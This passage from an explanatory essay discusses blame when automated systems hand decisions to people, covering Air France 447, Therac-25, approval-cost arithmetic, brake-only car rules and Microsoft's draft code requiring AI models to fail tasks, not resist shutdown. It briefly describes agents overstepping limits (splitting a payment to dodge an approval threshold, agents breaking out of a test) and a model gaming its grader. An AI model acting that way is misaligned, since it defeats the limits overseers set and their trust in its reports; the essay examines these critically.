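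One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed to work. The autopilot handed control to the pilots, much as the payment agent hands over a doubtful invoice, and the plane's automatic protection against stalling switched off at the same time. A junior pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. At one point one pilot was pulling while another pushed, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. When the nose was very high, the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

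French investigators found several causes, including the frozen sensors, how the system gave feedback, and the crew's training and responses. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

The pilots made a fatal mistake, which Elish does not deny, but she objects to a design that gives people control only at the worst moment. Both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated Airbus planes, so they had little practice at flying one by hand. The same problem could affect any system that hands uncertain cases to people, because as the machine improves, people get fewer and harder cases to practise on.

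Official rules can reinforce the blame placed on people. Under US regulations, the pilot in command is directly responsible for operating the aircraft. Regulators also count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Elish points out that if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed under these rules.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses. If a technician entered certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but reported that it had not, so the technician gave another. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish notes that the Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the autopilot on Flight 447 performed as designed after a sensor failed. This suggests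 that people blame the maker when a machine malfunctions but the nearest human when it works as built. That is almost the opposite of the view that people hold makers responsible for a machine's choices. But Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, and they differ in other ways. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and the overdoses became public only after months of investigation had found the manufacturer at fault.

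*In the loop, out of sync* reports a more direct test. In the first of its two experiments, 260 people read about Astra, an AI that sorts hospital patients by urgency. Astra wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. In one version a nurse had to authorise Astra's decisions, in another she could intervene when necessary, and in a third she had no control once the system was running. People held Astra about equally responsible in all three. The nurse's responsibility rating hardly differed between the first two versions, but both ratings differed by more than 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect, from her rating when she had no control.

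It is reasonable to hold a nurse more responsible if she could have stopped the mistake. The result of the second experiment, with 520 people, is more concerning. It also varied whether the system was under meaningful control, which meant that the system responded to the reasons people would think mattered and that someone who understood it could be identified as answerable for what it did. When the system did not meet these conditions, people held the hospital's IT staff and board, who had designed and bought it, more responsible, but they did not hold the nurse any less responsible.

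The cost rule shows why a company might like having users approve its agent's actions. Suppose a developer normally pays for all the harm its agent does, but only half if the user approved the action. The user catches 10% of the errors.

| | Agent acts alone | User approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's average cost | $100 | $45 |
| User's average cost | $0 | $65 |
| Total | $100 | $110 |

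Adding a request for approval reduces the harm from $100 to $90, but the user pays half of the remaining harm and spends $20 worth of time checking. The developer saves $55, while everyone together is $10 worse off. A developer in this position has no financial reason to find out whether users read the requests.

Deferral can therefore shift blame to a person without giving that person much control. Elish describes Tesla's 2015 proposal that drivers approve each automatic lane change by using the turn signal. A driver who signals without checking the mirror has agreed to the manoeuvre but has no real control over it, and after a crash the car's records would look the same as if the driver had checked. In experiments on shared control of cars, people judged a machine more leniently when a human had also made a mistake.

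The share of errors that reviewers catch is a fair measure of how much control they have. Before a company calls its reviewers responsible, it could insert known errors into their work and count how many they catch. If they catch only one in ten, the company should give them more time or better information, or stop asking them to review decisions.

### When a machine declines to choose

A carmaker might try to avoid the problem by building a car that never chooses between people. In an emergency, the car would always brake in its lane, so it would never swerve onto the pavement and hit a pedestrian to save its passenger.

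Suppose a car is programmed to brake but never swerve. A child runs into the road, and the car hits her because it cannot stop in time, although it could have gone around her in the empty next lane. The engineers knew when they wrote the rule that it would sometimes kill people whom a swerve would have saved, even though nobody selected this child as a victim. They made that choice in advance, as they would have by writing a rule about when to swerve. The rule may still be a good one, since swerving cars can roll over or hit people their sensors missed. But the company has to defend it by comparing the deaths under each rule, and cannot just say that the car made no choice.

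An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister took a position between refusing to choose who is harmed and choosing freely. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), prohibits distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits setting one victim off against another, but says that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. People who create the risks of driving may not sacrifice those who are not involved, so a car could not drive onto the pavement and sacrifice a pedestrian to save its passenger.

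The German rule lets a car choose but limits the reasons for its choice. It would let a car steer round a child into an empty lane. The rule is less clear when there is one person in the next lane and two in the car's own. The general aim of reducing injuries would favour steering toward the one person, but the ban on offsetting victims against one another seems to forbid it. The commission acknowledged that engineers cannot reduce true dilemmas to clear standard rules.

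A company might still prefer a car that only brakes, because people often judge harmful omissions less harshly than harmful acts. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, told people about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. He knows the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another the opponent orders it himself and the player says nothing. The player's aim and the result are the same in both, but many participants thought it was worse to recommend the dressing.

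Machines may not benefit from this leniency toward failures to act, since the experiments with runaway mine trains and drone strikes found no consistent sign of it. Under the path model of blame, it should matter whether the machine had a duty to act. We expect a robot caregiver to catch a man who trips because that is its job, but we don't expect the same of a passing delivery robot. Similarly, a car's emergency system exists to prevent collisions, so its maker can hardly claim that it had no duty to act.

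Waiting for a person can also cause harm, as it did in the Uber crash. The system left the decision to the operator for one second before braking but did not alert her, and at 40 mph a car travels nearly 60 feet in that time. The German commission wanted cars designed so that sudden handovers to the driver would be practically unnecessary and the car would reach a safe condition by itself in an emergency. This fits the cost rule, because a person who needs several seconds to understand what is happening has a catch rate near zero in a one-second emergency.

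### Microsoft's rule that a model should fail first

An AI agent usually has more time than a car, so it can more often stop without hurting anyone. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the AI models it builds itself. The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the models would have to treat any violation of the code as a failure and never resist correction or shutdown. According to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026), they would also have to stay within the bounds operators set and could not widen their own goals. The same limits would apply to any other AI systems they gave work to.

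Suppose our payment agent has to pay every supplier by Friday but needs approval for anything over $10,000. A $12,000 invoice arrives while the manager is on holiday. The agent could split the payment into two of $6,000, which would complete the task without technically exceeding the limit. Under the draft code, it should leave the invoice unpaid and report that it could not finish the task.

The best argument for the code is that nobody can list every workaround in advance. The manager set a limit on payments without thinking of split invoices, and a rule against splitting them would leave other ways round the limit. An agent that breaks rules that seem pointless relies on its own judgement of what they are for, and its developers cannot yet be sure that judgement is good. The Hugging Face attack, which Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called "a warning shot", shows the danger. If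 the agents with impossible tasks had treated breaking out of the test as a failure, they could have stopped and reported the problem, which OpenAI would have wanted to know about.

An agent that stops when it reaches a limit gives people more control than one that routinely asks for approval. A manager who gets 50 requests a day may approve them all without reading them. If the agent instead stops and leaves a supplier unpaid, the supplier will call, and the manager will have a real decision to make and will know why the agent stopped. If the supplier is angry, it is fair to blame the person who set the limit and can change it.

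The best argument against the code is that it treats failure as safe when it often isn't. Suppose an agent moving a hospital's records to a new server reaches a file it has no permission to copy. If it stops, doctors may be unable to open either the old records or the new ones. A sensible human technician might copy the file and explain afterwards. The code measures only whether the agent followed the rules, not whether breaking a rule would do less harm than stopping. People tired of failed tasks may also give their agents very broad permissions. The agents would then follow the code perfectly, but the limits would no longer give anyone much control.

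It is also uncertain whether training can produce models that follow the code. In training, a violation counts as a failure only if the grader detects it. A model that has learned to produce what its grader rewards, like the one Højmark and colleagues studied, might avoid only the violations that the grader catches. Microsoft has no results on this yet. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company had not begun training models on the draft and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide its models from 2027.

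For most office work, the argument for the code seems stronger. An operator can reduce the harm of stopping by planning for it, for example by requiring the agent to keep the old records available until it has copied everything. It is much harder to plan for every rule an agent might decide to break. But the code helps little when there is no safe way to stop. A car about to hit someone cannot fail its task and wait for instructions, because it will hit or miss them while it waits.
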